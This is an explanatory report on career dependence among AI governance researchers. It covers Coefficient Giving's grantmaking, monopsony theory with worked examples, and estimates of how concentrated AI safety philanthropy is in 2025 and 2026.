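# Career dependence on a dominant funder among AI governance researchers

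## Who employs AI governance researchers, and who pays the employers?

AI governance research is the study of the policies, laws, institutions and company practices that could steer the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility that people will use very capable AI systems to do mass harm or that developers will lose control of the systems they build. Most of the philanthropic money for this part of the field passes through one organization, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The money it directs comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana.

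A researcher who has never applied to Coefficient Giving or signed anything with it may still hold a job that its grants pay for. When most jobs in a field depend on one funder, that dependence may affect which topics researchers choose, where they work and what opinions they publish. Economists call a market with one buyer, or one buyer large enough to set the terms, a monopsony.

### The work and the employers

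Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered subjects that give a fair picture of the field's work. Some researchers study technical questions that policy depends on, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or how to protect it from theft. Others work out policy proposals in enough detail for governments to debate them, or design practices for AI companies, including incident reporting and outside audits. The field also includes lawyers who study liability and antitrust, specialists in international agreements, and analysts who estimate how fast AI will advance and which threats will come first.

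The call excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophe. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff distinguish the community concerned with extreme risk from a larger one that works on AI ethics, including discrimination, transparency and the distribution of power. The two overlap, but the ethics community has its own professional roles and institutions, and its researchers do not necessarily depend on the same donors.

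Six kinds of employer hire for work on catastrophic risk:

- Nonprofit research institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Oxford University, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.
- Think tanks with a wider remit, such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).
- University centers, of which the best known is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).
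- Advocacy groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.
- Governments, for example through the UK AI Security Institute.
- AI companies, among them Anthropic and OpenAI, which employ their own policy staff.

Governments and companies have their own revenue. The nonprofits and university centers need donors or grants, although some, including RAND, also do contract research for government. All seven of the nonprofit and university employers named here have received money from Open Philanthropy. The importance of that money varies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation received a single AI governance grant, in 2016, while CSET would not exist without one.

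### From Good Ventures to a salary

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna. Coefficient Giving's employees find and evaluate its grantees.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a grant is usually made. A grant investigator chooses an organization, more often through the team's own search than through an open application. The investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the candidate's time. It covers the planned work, the obstacles and what the organization would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator then argues the case to a manager and senior leadership. If they agree, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a body that holds the money. This may be the Good Ventures Foundation, one of Coefficient Giving's own grantmaking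 entities, or a charity that hosts a donor-advised fund, which is an account from which a donor recommends gifts. That body does the legal checks, formally approves the grant and pays the grantee.

The paying body has the legal authority to decide on a grant, but in practice Coefficient Giving's staff almost always determine the outcome beforehand. More than 99.5% of the grants they conditionally approve receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

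Good Ventures still influences which grants are made. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, possibly including some conservative groups working on AI policy. Such refusals are rare at the final step, so presumably investigators decide earlier not to propose these grants, or staff look for another donor. The donors also help govern Coefficient Giving. According to its *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the boards of both the company that employs the grantmakers and the nonprofit that employs the researchers, and Moskovitz sits on both.

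The funding chain can look odd to grantees because their money comes from an entity with a different name from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving explains why in one of the first answers in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET. The award is also listed on Good Ventures' website, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET announced that a later increase brought the total above $100 million for 2019 to 2025, by which time the center had more than 50 full-time staff and described Open Philanthropy as its main funder. An analyst at CSET answers to a manager at Georgetown and has no agreement with Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but the analyst's job depends on an arrangement between the university and the funder in which the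 analyst takes no part.

This arrangement creates dependence because grants end. When Coefficient Giving first funds a governance project or organization, it usually prefers to give between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, and then to consider a renewal. For most grants, an investigator asks for progress updates, commonly every six months. As the end date approaches, the staff investigate again, looking at what the grantee has achieved and at the case for more money. An employer whose budget depends on renewal may be unable to promise a researcher a job after the current grant ends.

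The investigator's opinion counts for more than the paperwork. Some grantees must send reports to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts one of the donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving tells them to spend minimal time on these reports because its staff typically never see them and don't use them to decide on renewals. A grantee that wants to significantly change its budget or program asks its program officer.

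The funder can also affect which jobs exist. Internal discussion at Coefficient Giving occasionally leads to a substantial revision of a proposal, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire. This influence does not amount to control over what a researcher concludes. Grantmakers also advise grantees on matters such as budgets and the running of boards. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger warned against taking such involvement too far, criticizing the habit of funders who think they have all the answers and fit grantees into their own vision, "almost like subcontractors."

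Coefficient Giving funds some people directly, through a program for individuals who want to study, take unpaid internships or change careers. It also supports fellowships and mentorship schemes that bring newcomers into the field. For research projects, it generally prefers applicants who work with an established institution, so the typical researcher receives its money through an employer.

### How this money built the field

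The community concerned with catastrophic AI risk is older than its largest funder. Campos and Schiff trace the community to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, and to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A small group of private donors supported the early work. In the 2010s the community drew closer to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources, and got much of its money and staff from that movement.

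Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) lists 37 grants with at least some governance purpose, starting with one to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy roughly estimates that 22 of them went almost entirely to governance. Seventeen of the 37 date from 2020, when the recipients included RAND, CNAS, Stanford University and the World Economic Forum.

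Several of these grants followed a person from one institution to another. Open Philanthropy supported the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, and in 2020 it funded GovAI, the group he had founded at Oxford. In a field this young, funding an institution could be nearly the same as funding a particular researcher.

In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy based much of its case for funding CSET on the center's first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. It wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It also worried that the center might draw regulators' attention to AI too early. Helen Toner, a member of CSET's founding team, had previously been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

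Open Philanthropy explained its decision to fund AI governance by starting with a precedent from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Its findings helped bring about the Nunn–Lugar Act, under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of weapons. Open Philanthropy hoped for comparable influence over what it called transformative AI, meaning software that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. It paid for research into which policies would help, advocacy for those it had come to favor, advice to governments and companies, and recruitment and training.

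Open Philanthropy was wary of funding any policy that might backfire. It gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If the grant instead had a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and the same 40% chance of success, its expected value would fall to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units. Open Philanthropy called this problem "sign uncertainty" and met it more often in AI governance than in, for example, its grants for technical AI safety research.

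A funder that reasons this way has reason to consider which policies a proposal is likely to promote, as well as how good the proposal is. It could value two equally competent reports differently because they support opposite policies. But Open Philanthropy also said it would fund useful work whether or not the grantee was interested in transformative AI, and it told applicants in the later call for proposals to expect that many strong candidates would disagree significantly with most of the staff.

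Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says the organization had operated for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and now wanted to work with many donors. It turned its programs into funds that other donors could join. In 2025, donors gave over $1 billion on its advice across all causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

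For AI governance, that change is probably smaller than the totals suggest. By the time Coefficient Giving took its new name, outside donors had given more than $300 million in total, mostly to global health, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Coefficient Giving advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety, who may choose differently from Good Ventures. But they draw on recommendations from the same staff, so a grantee can gain a second donor without getting a second, independent evaluation of its work.

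Tuna and Moskovitz still have great influence over the pace of spending. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures committed a further $3.5 billion to global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) attributes the acceleration mainly to the couple's wish to spend faster.

### The other funders

Researchers and their employers can also seek money elsewhere:

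- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds of its own. It received early operating support from the organization that is now Coefficient Giving, as Coefficient Giving (2025) noted.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in total. It closed in August 2026, and a new Transformative AI Fund took over much of its territory with about $1 million to start, according to Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.
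- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, makes grants on AI misuse and on cooperation between advanced AI systems, and also invests for profit.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for needs that cannot wait.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is starting to fund work on what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models.

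Considerably more money may be coming, much of it from the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan was concerned that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies would come to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

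## Can a charitable funder be a monopsonist?

Economists developed the theory of monopsony to explain how firms set wages. Coefficient Giving sells nothing, has no shareholders and does not employ most of the researchers whose work it pays for. Parts of the theory still apply, but more to what researchers work on than to what they earn.

### How a monopsonist sets pay

The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony" in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) as a counterpart to monopoly, a market with one seller. According to Thornton's *Retrospectives* (2004), she credited the classicist B. L. Hallward with coining it. Its Greek roots roughly mean "a single buyer of fish relish".

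The theory depends on the elasticity of labor supply to the employer, or e, which is the percentage of its workers an employer would lose if it cut pay by 1% while other employers kept theirs the same. If e is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workers. Under perfect competition e is infinite, so an employer that cut wages by a cent would lose everyone. Alan Manning's *Monopsony in Motion* (2003) starts from the observation that this is implausible.

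The pay rule follows from the definition of e. Let V be the value of one worker's output, w the wage, and L the number of people willing to work at that wage. The employer keeps V − w on each worker, or (V − w) × L altogether. If it raises the wage by a small amount, Δw, it pays an extra L × Δw to the people it already employs. It also attracts ΔL new workers and gains (V − w) × ΔL from them. At the best wage for the employer, the cost equals the gain:

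L × Δw = (V − w) × ΔL

Since e = (ΔL/L) ÷ (Δw/w), this simplifies to V − w = w/e, and therefore:

w = V × e/(1 + e)

The markdown, V − w, is the gap between what a worker's output is worth to the employer and what the worker earns. As a share of the wage, it equals 1/e. In Boal and Ransom's example in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, an elasticity of five gives a markdown of 20% of the wage.

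Suppose each worker produces $100,000 of work a year, and an employer who wants L workers has to offer a yearly wage of 40 + 0.5L thousand dollars. A few people will work for little more than $40,000, and each additional worker asks for $500 more than the last. If many employers compete, they bid the wage up to $100,000, and 120 people will work, because 40 + 0.5 × 120 = 100.

A single employer does better by hiring fewer workers. Its wage bill is L × (40 + 0.5L), or 40L + 0.5L², so each additional worker adds 40 + L to the bill. The employer stops hiring when this addition reaches 100, the value of each worker's output, which happens at 60 workers and a wage of 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. A 61st worker would accept $70,500, but everyone gets the same wage, so the other 60 would each receive $500 more. Hiring that worker would therefore cost $100,500 for $100,000 of work.

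The formula gives the same answer. An extra $1,000 of pay attracts two more workers, so at this point e = 2 × 70/60 = 2.33, and the wage in thousands of dollars is 100 × 2.33/3.33 = 70. The employer keeps $30,000 of the $100,000 that each of its 60 workers produces. It does not hire another 60 people who would have done work worth $100,000 for that amount or less.

### Power without a single buyer

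The formula doesn't include the number of employers, so *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), a survey of the research, defines monopsony power by the elasticity alone. An employer can have power over its workers even if it has many rivals, and a very large employer can have little if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes. The survey groups the causes of monopsony power into three types: concentration of employers, the difficulty of finding jobs, and differences in what workers want from a job.

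The traditional cause of monopsony power is concentration. In one standard model, the elasticity of labor supply to an employer equals the elasticity for the whole market divided by that employer's share of the jobs. Suppose a 1% pay rise across the market draws in 1% more workers. An employer with half the jobs then has an elasticity of 2 and pays two-thirds of what the work is worth, while one with a tenth of the jobs has an elasticity of 10 and pays about 91%. Economists have criticized this model, but it explains why investigators usually look at market shares first.

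The difficulty of finding jobs matters because workers cannot leave for openings they have not heard about. NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* notes that news of many vacancies spreads only through social networks. This is a reasonable description of a small field in which people know one another.

Caldwell and colleagues think differences in what workers want are probably the most important cause. These differences are also the most relevant cause for AI governance. A researcher who believes that AI could cause a global catastrophe may not see a better-paid job in tax policy as a substitute for their current one. Attachment to the mission then gives some power to every employer that offers work on it. Specialized skills have a similar effect. Someone who has spent five years on verifying international AI agreements will find few other employers willing to pay for exactly that knowledge.

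Manning (2003), in *The real thin theory*, argued that the modern explanations have more in common with the old one than they seem to. They too assume that labor markets are "thin," in the sense that few jobs suit a given worker at a given time. This is a subtler kind of thinness than that of the textbook company town. The AI governance market is thin in the plain sense as well.

Some degree of monopsony power appears to be normal. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies that estimate the elasticity and found a median of 1.9 and a mean of 3.0. Half of the estimates lie between 1.2 and 3.7. At the median, the pay rule gives a wage of about 66% of the value of output. But employers may not fully use this power, for example because a minimum wage binds them or because badly paid workers put in less effort. In one study that the survey discusses, the elasticity rose from between 1 and 2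 in the short run to between 4 and 6 in the long run, once workers had had time to move.

If Coefficient Giving has some monopsony power, it resembles most employers in that respect. The interesting questions are whether it has much more of that power than they do, and how it uses it.

### Professors as a test case

Universities are the closest case economists have studied in detail. Most are public or nonprofit, they employ specialists, and their staff care about more than money.

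Ransom (1993), in *Seniority and Monopsony in the Academic Labor Market*, found that professors who had stayed longer at one university earned roughly 5 to 15% less than colleagues with the same total experience who had moved. Ransom attributed this to moving costs, which let a university underpay professors who have settled. The gap probably overstates the markdown, because universities have to offer new professors more at the start if those professors expect to be underpaid later.

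Monks and Robinson (2001) disputed this finding in *The Returns to Seniority in Academic Labor Markets*. Using a 1993 national survey of faculty, they found that pay rose with seniority once they controlled for whether each professor had previously changed jobs. The seniority penalty is therefore weak evidence of monopsony on its own.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) later measured the elasticity directly in *Monopsony Power in Higher Education*, using data on 1,755 American colleges and universities from 2002 to 2017. When applications to a university rise, it usually wants more faculty the following year. If it has to raise pay to hire them, it does not simply take the market wage as given, and the elasticity can be estimated from the size of the raise. The last column of the table applies the pay rule to the study's estimates.

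| Faculty group | Elasticity | Pay as a share of output value, if the university used all its power |
|---|---|---|
| All tenure-track | 5.1 | 84% |
| Full professors | 1.8 | 64% |
| Associate professors | 3.0 | 75% |
| Assistant professors | 7.7 | 89% |
| Not on the tenure track | 28.6 | 97% |

The estimate for non-tenure-track faculty is statistically indistinguishable from perfect competition. This is surprising, because universities have a reputation for exploiting these badly paid teachers. Goolsbee and Syverson point out that the teachers' pay can be low simply because many people want the work. Similarly, low salaries at an AI governance nonprofit would not prove that its funder was holding them down.

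A university's power increased with its share of faculty jobs nationally, but its share of the jobs in its local area or state made no difference. A university of median size faced an elasticity above 7, while one larger than 90% of the others faced an elasticity of 1.8. More prestigious universities also had more power, presumably because professors do not regard a job elsewhere as equivalent. For specialists, then, the relevant market is everyone who hires for the specialty, wherever they are, and a researcher's attachment to a particular institution can matter as much as the number of institutions.

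### When the buyer is a charity

Goolsbee and Syverson measured how much monopsony power universities have but mostly left open how much of it they use, because it is unclear what a nonprofit is trying to maximize. The same is true of a grantmaker. Nobody at Coefficient Giving gets richer if grantees pay low salaries. The funder has some reason to economize, since it could spend the savings on other projects, but if it wants to build a new field, it also has reason to fund salaries high enough to attract people.

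But pay is only one term of a job. Caldwell and colleagues explain that an employer with market power has an incentive to mark down the value of the whole job, including working conditions. They cite a study of Brazilian textile firms that provided too little of the working conditions that women valued. Those conditions accounted for the entire gender gap in compensation that the firms' market power produced. A buyer with power over researchers could likewise pay generous salaries and use its power to worsen some other term.

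For researchers, one of the most valuable terms is the freedom to choose what to study. The best-known evidence comes from Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc and looking for permanent work. Williams (2015) reports in *Scientific workforce* that 66 of the biologists had received more than one job offer, 164 offers in all. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary and whether the employer would let the scientist publish, reward publication, or let the scientist continue existing research.

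When Stern compared offers made to the same person, the ones with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. This trade-off did not appear across the whole group because the best scientists tend to attract offers that are better in every respect. The sample is small, and biologists entering industry differ from policy researchers, but the study shows that scientists will give up money for control over their work.

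Williams also describes a 2008 model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein that builds on this finding. In the model, a scientist's outside option (the best alternative if the present job ends) is worth R, and z is the extra pay that would make up for having to follow a research strategy the scientist dislikes. A university that leaves the choice of strategy to the scientist can pay R. A firm that keeps the choice must pay R + (1 − α)z, where α is the probability that the scientist would have preferred the firm's strategy. The more often the two agree, the less extra the firm has to pay. If R is 80, z is 20 and α is 0.75, the firm pays 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 85.

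The reasoning also works in the other direction, from pay to control. Suppose a researcher has a job worth 100, counting salary and everything else, as long as the work is on his or her preferred topic. The outside option is worth 80. Each step away from the preferred topic toward one that the funder favors costs the researcher 5. After d steps the job is worth 100 − 5d, and the researcher will keep it as long as:

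100 − 5d ≥ 80, so d ≤ (100 − 80)/5 = 4

The researcher will move at most four steps before leaving. If a pay rise makes the job worth 110 and nothing else changes, the limit rises to six steps. If the outside option improves to 90 instead, the limit falls to two. Higher pay increases dependence because the researcher has more to lose. In the first example an employer used its power to pay less, but here the more generous employer has more influence.

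*Unit 6 The firm and its employees*, from the CORE Econ textbook, distinguishes two kinds of employer power. An employer has power over wages if it can pay less by hiring fewer people. It has power over people if it can threaten them with a serious loss, which it can do when the job it offers is better than their alternative. A charity has little motive to use the first kind, but one with views about which work is useful might use the second, perhaps without meaning to.

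Four steps is an upper limit, because it assumes that a researcher who refuses to move will certainly lose the job. In the models of workplace discipline that Caldwell and colleagues review, the loss is only a risk. Let P be the researcher's estimate of the chance that refusing will end the funding. Refusing is then worth 100 − 20P on average, and moving d steps is worth 100 − 5d, so the researcher moves only if d is no more than 4P. A researcher who puts P at 50% will move up to two steps, while one who puts it at 10% will not move even one.

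P in this calculation is the researcher's own estimate, which may be wrong. Even a funder that welcomes disagreement can cause self-censorship, the withholding of a view or a project because of expected consequences, if researchers believe that it punishes dissent. Researchers' fears are therefore not enough to show that a funder punishes dissent.

Steering can also be useful. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, scientists who are free to choose may spend years on puzzles with little practical value, and a firm can direct them to more valuable work. A funder with a good sense of which policy questions are urgent might improve the field by drawing researchers toward them. Under the theory, researchers will move in the funder's direction, but whether that is a loss depends on whether they or the funder judged the topic better.

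### Does the label fit Coefficient Giving?

Jack Lewars, who runs the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, argued in 2026 that Coefficient Giving's position resembles a monopsony. He acknowledged that AI safety has several other funders, but thought the test should be how large they are and how heavily grantees rely on each one, not how many there are. He said that if a grantee's main funder left, often no other funder could become its majority funder.

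Lewars described two consequences that fit the theory. The first is that one program officer, deciding under uncertainty, can practically determine whether an organization survives. He had sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. The second is that a dominant buyer shapes the market, because smaller organizations tend to follow its judgment about which causes and groups deserve attention. Lewars disclosed a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory business and a small fund, and his remedy is for donors to support more large grantmakers.

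Lewars's test is close to the modern definition of monopsony because it depends on the grantee's alternatives rather than the literal number of buyers. But the elasticity of supply describes what happens when a buyer makes its terms slightly worse, whereas Lewars asks what happens when the buyer withdraws altogether. A grantee that could not survive a withdrawal might still be able to refuse an unwelcome condition if the funder values its work and has no good substitute for it, which is more likely in a field with few experienced people.

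The analogy is also weaker because Coefficient Giving mostly buys projects and considers each budget separately, while an employer in Robinson's theory buys labor at a single wage and limits hiring to keep that wage down. If the employer in the first example could pay each worker the least that person would accept, it would hire all 120 instead of stopping at 60, at wages from about $40,000 to $100,000, with an average of $70,000. A funder that negotiates grants one by one might therefore have a great deal of power without funding fewer people than a competitive market would. When it does turn proposals down, the more likely reasons are that its budget is limited or that it thinks the work is not good enough.

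A grantee's work also has no market price. A coal company can compare a miner's wage with the price of the coal, but the value of a report on AI regulation is a matter of judgment, and the funder makes that judgment itself when it decides on the grant. Nobody can therefore calculate the markdown on a governance researcher's salary as economists do for baseball players.

Employers also stand between the funder and the researcher, as Georgetown University does at CSET. Two institutes supported by the same funder can still bid against each other for a researcher, so the market for pay may be fairly competitive. But they offer much less protection to someone who has offended that funder, and for a researcher worried about its opinion they may amount to a single buyer. A measure of concentration based on employers would miss this shared dependence.

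Finally, a charitable funder in this field is not literally a monopsonist, because governments, AI companies and other donors also pay for researchers' work. It could still be one in the modern sense, which depends on how good those alternatives are for a particular researcher. "Dominant buyer" is the more accurate term for a funder in this position, and its power will vary from one researcher to another.

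### Predictions

If Coefficient Giving's dominance holds down salaries, competition from other funders should raise them. In baseball, each player's contract bound him to one team until 1976, and teams did not compete for players. Boal and Ransom report that salaries rose rapidly whenever a rival league appeared, as in 1882, 1901 and 1913, and usually fell by about half when the dominant league bought out the rival or merged with it. In AI governance, a new funder would bring new money as well as competition. Extra demand can raise pay even in a competitive market, so a rise in salaries would not by itself show that Coefficient Giving's dominance had held them down. A better test would be a merger or split of funders that left total spending unchanged.

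The second worked example leads to different predictions, which concern the direction of research. Among researchers with similar views and pay, those with good alternatives should stay closer to their preferred topics and disagree with the funder more openly. A tenured professor, for example, should adapt less to the funder's priorities than an analyst on a one-year contract. Researchers should become more accommodating if the dominant funder raises their pay, and less so if other employers offer more. If researchers' work follows the funder's priorities equally closely whatever their alternatives, dependence is probably not the explanation.

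Another check is whether caution changes over the grant cycle. Researchers who fear the funder's reaction should be most cautious when a renewal is near, because the risk of losing money is greatest then, and least cautious early in a long grant that the funder cannot easily withdraw. The effect should be weaker for people who expect renewal whatever they write.

Comparing different researchers could easily mislead, for the same reason Stern's first comparison did. The most respected researchers may also have the best alternatives, the safest grants and the most confidence in their own opinions. It would be better to follow the same researcher through a change of funder and see whether their choice of topics or willingness to criticize changes too.

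## How concentrated is the money, and how many jobs depend on it?

AI governance researchers work for dozens of organizations, and no single employer has much more than a tenth of the jobs, but their funding is far more concentrated. Coefficient Giving directed about 72% of the AI safety grants that the main philanthropic funders made in 2025, and it will probably direct a little over half in 2026. Both shares cover all AI safety work because the available totals do not separate governance from technical research.

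### What each funder gives

The most recent figures are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of November 1, 2026. Manifund runs a platform where donors can fund publicly posted projects, so it appears in its own table. It based its estimates on grant databases, funders' announcements, job advertisements and a few private communications. The shares below are calculated from its dollar figures.

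| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
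| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, lets several donors share one panel of evaluators. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, mostly supports academics. The four smaller funders are Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund (with its predecessor), the training organization BlueDot Impact, and the GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German technology investor launched in September 2026.

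The 2025 column mostly records grants already made, while the 2026 column relies heavily on plans. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page it has since removed.

The estimate for Coefficient Giving is firmer. In September 2026, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the organization was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

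These funding shares could soon change again. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It is unclear how independent that money would be.

### The concentration index

Economists often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. It runs from near 0, when there are many small buyers, to 10,000, when there is only one. For 2025, the four largest funders contribute almost all of the total:

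72.2² + 10.6² + 6.2² + 5.3² + (smaller terms) ≈ 5,400

For 2026, the expected figures give:

54.0² + 13.5² + 10.8² + 5.4² + 5.4² + (smaller terms) ≈ 3,300

Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The guidelines are meant for company mergers, so the comparison is loose, but the index for AI safety funding was three times that threshold in 2025 and will be nearly twice the threshold in 2026.

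Coefficient Giving's share accounts for most of both results. A single buyer with more than about 42% of a market pushes the index above 1,800 by itself, because 42.4² is about 1,800, so the number of other funders makes little difference. Manifund's database of AI safety grants going back to 2007 lists more than 800 funders, but most are too small to affect the index.

The conclusion would change if the index fell to 1,800. By the same arithmetic, the table would have to be missing about $415 million in 2025, or $650 million in 2026, for that to happen, assuming the missing money came from many small funders.

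### How far off could these figures be?

Some AI safety grants are not public. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's grants database omitted $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. The 2025 records also look incomplete, because the public list for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund shows 189 grants that year, while Alexander Berger counted more than 200 for technical AI safety alone in his annual letter. Including the missing grants would increase Coefficient Giving's share of the funding.

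On the other hand, Manifund's $409 million includes $85 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks, and some of that money may have paid for work unrelated to AI. Replacing the $409 million with Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million lowers the 2025 index to about 5,000. The $351 million may be too low, since Coefficient Giving does not mention governance among the areas that total covers.

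Double counting has a smaller effect, because the sums that could appear twice are small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, and both funders' totals may include it. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million that year, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own, so some of that money could also be counted twice.

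A more important problem is that one donor can give through several funds. Dustin Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, nearly as much as Jaan Tallinn, who had previously been its only funder. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Both funds have other people evaluate the applications, so a grantee gets a second opinion, but part of the money still comes from Moskovitz. If these gifts count as part of Coefficient Giving's share, the 2026 index rises to about 3,500.

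The opposite adjustment is to separate Good Ventures from Coefficient Giving's other donors, who supplied roughly a fifth of the money it directed across all causes in 2025. If their share was the same for AI safety, and if each of them was small and decided independently, the 2025 index would fall to about 3,500. The assumption of independence is generous, because the same staff advise them all.

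| Assumption | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 5,400 |
| 2025, Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million | 69% | 5,000 |
| 2025, Good Ventures separate from Coefficient Giving's other donors | 58% | 3,500 |
| 2026, Manifund's figures | 54% | 3,300 |
| 2026, with Moskovitz's gifts through other funds added to Coefficient Giving's share | 56% | 3,500 |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million and Longview only $60 million | 63% | 4,100 |

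Another estimate implies a much lower share. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That would mean donors gave $450 million to $750 million to AI safety, and Coefficient Giving's $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding would be only 22% to 37% of the total. The $168 million may exclude governance grants, and the estimate may define AI safety more broadly than Manifund does, but the gap is still too large to treat the 72% figure as precise.

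The totals are also a poor guide to how much money pays for work in a given year. A three-year grant normally counts in full when the funder approves it, but pays salaries for all three years. The totals can therefore overstate a funder's share of its grantees' budgets when it has just approved several large grants, and understate it in later years, when those grants are still paying for staff.

The concentration could be higher or lower for governance alone. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, which leaves about $250 million of Manifund's figure for everything else, including governance, training and community building. Schmidt Sciences mainly funds technical work, so it matters less to governance researchers than its total suggests. Macroscopic and Astralis probably matter more, because governance is the only AI program that Macroscopic names, and Astralis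 has funded the European team of the Institute for Law & AI.

### The funder's own account

In its October 2025 appeal for other donors, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures were "currently a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding." It added that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

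People disagree more about how much of the money depends on Good Ventures in particular. In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, posted corrections to what he considered misconceptions about which projects the organization funded and why (*lukeprog's Quick takes*, 2024). A commenter replied that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and would probably continue to.

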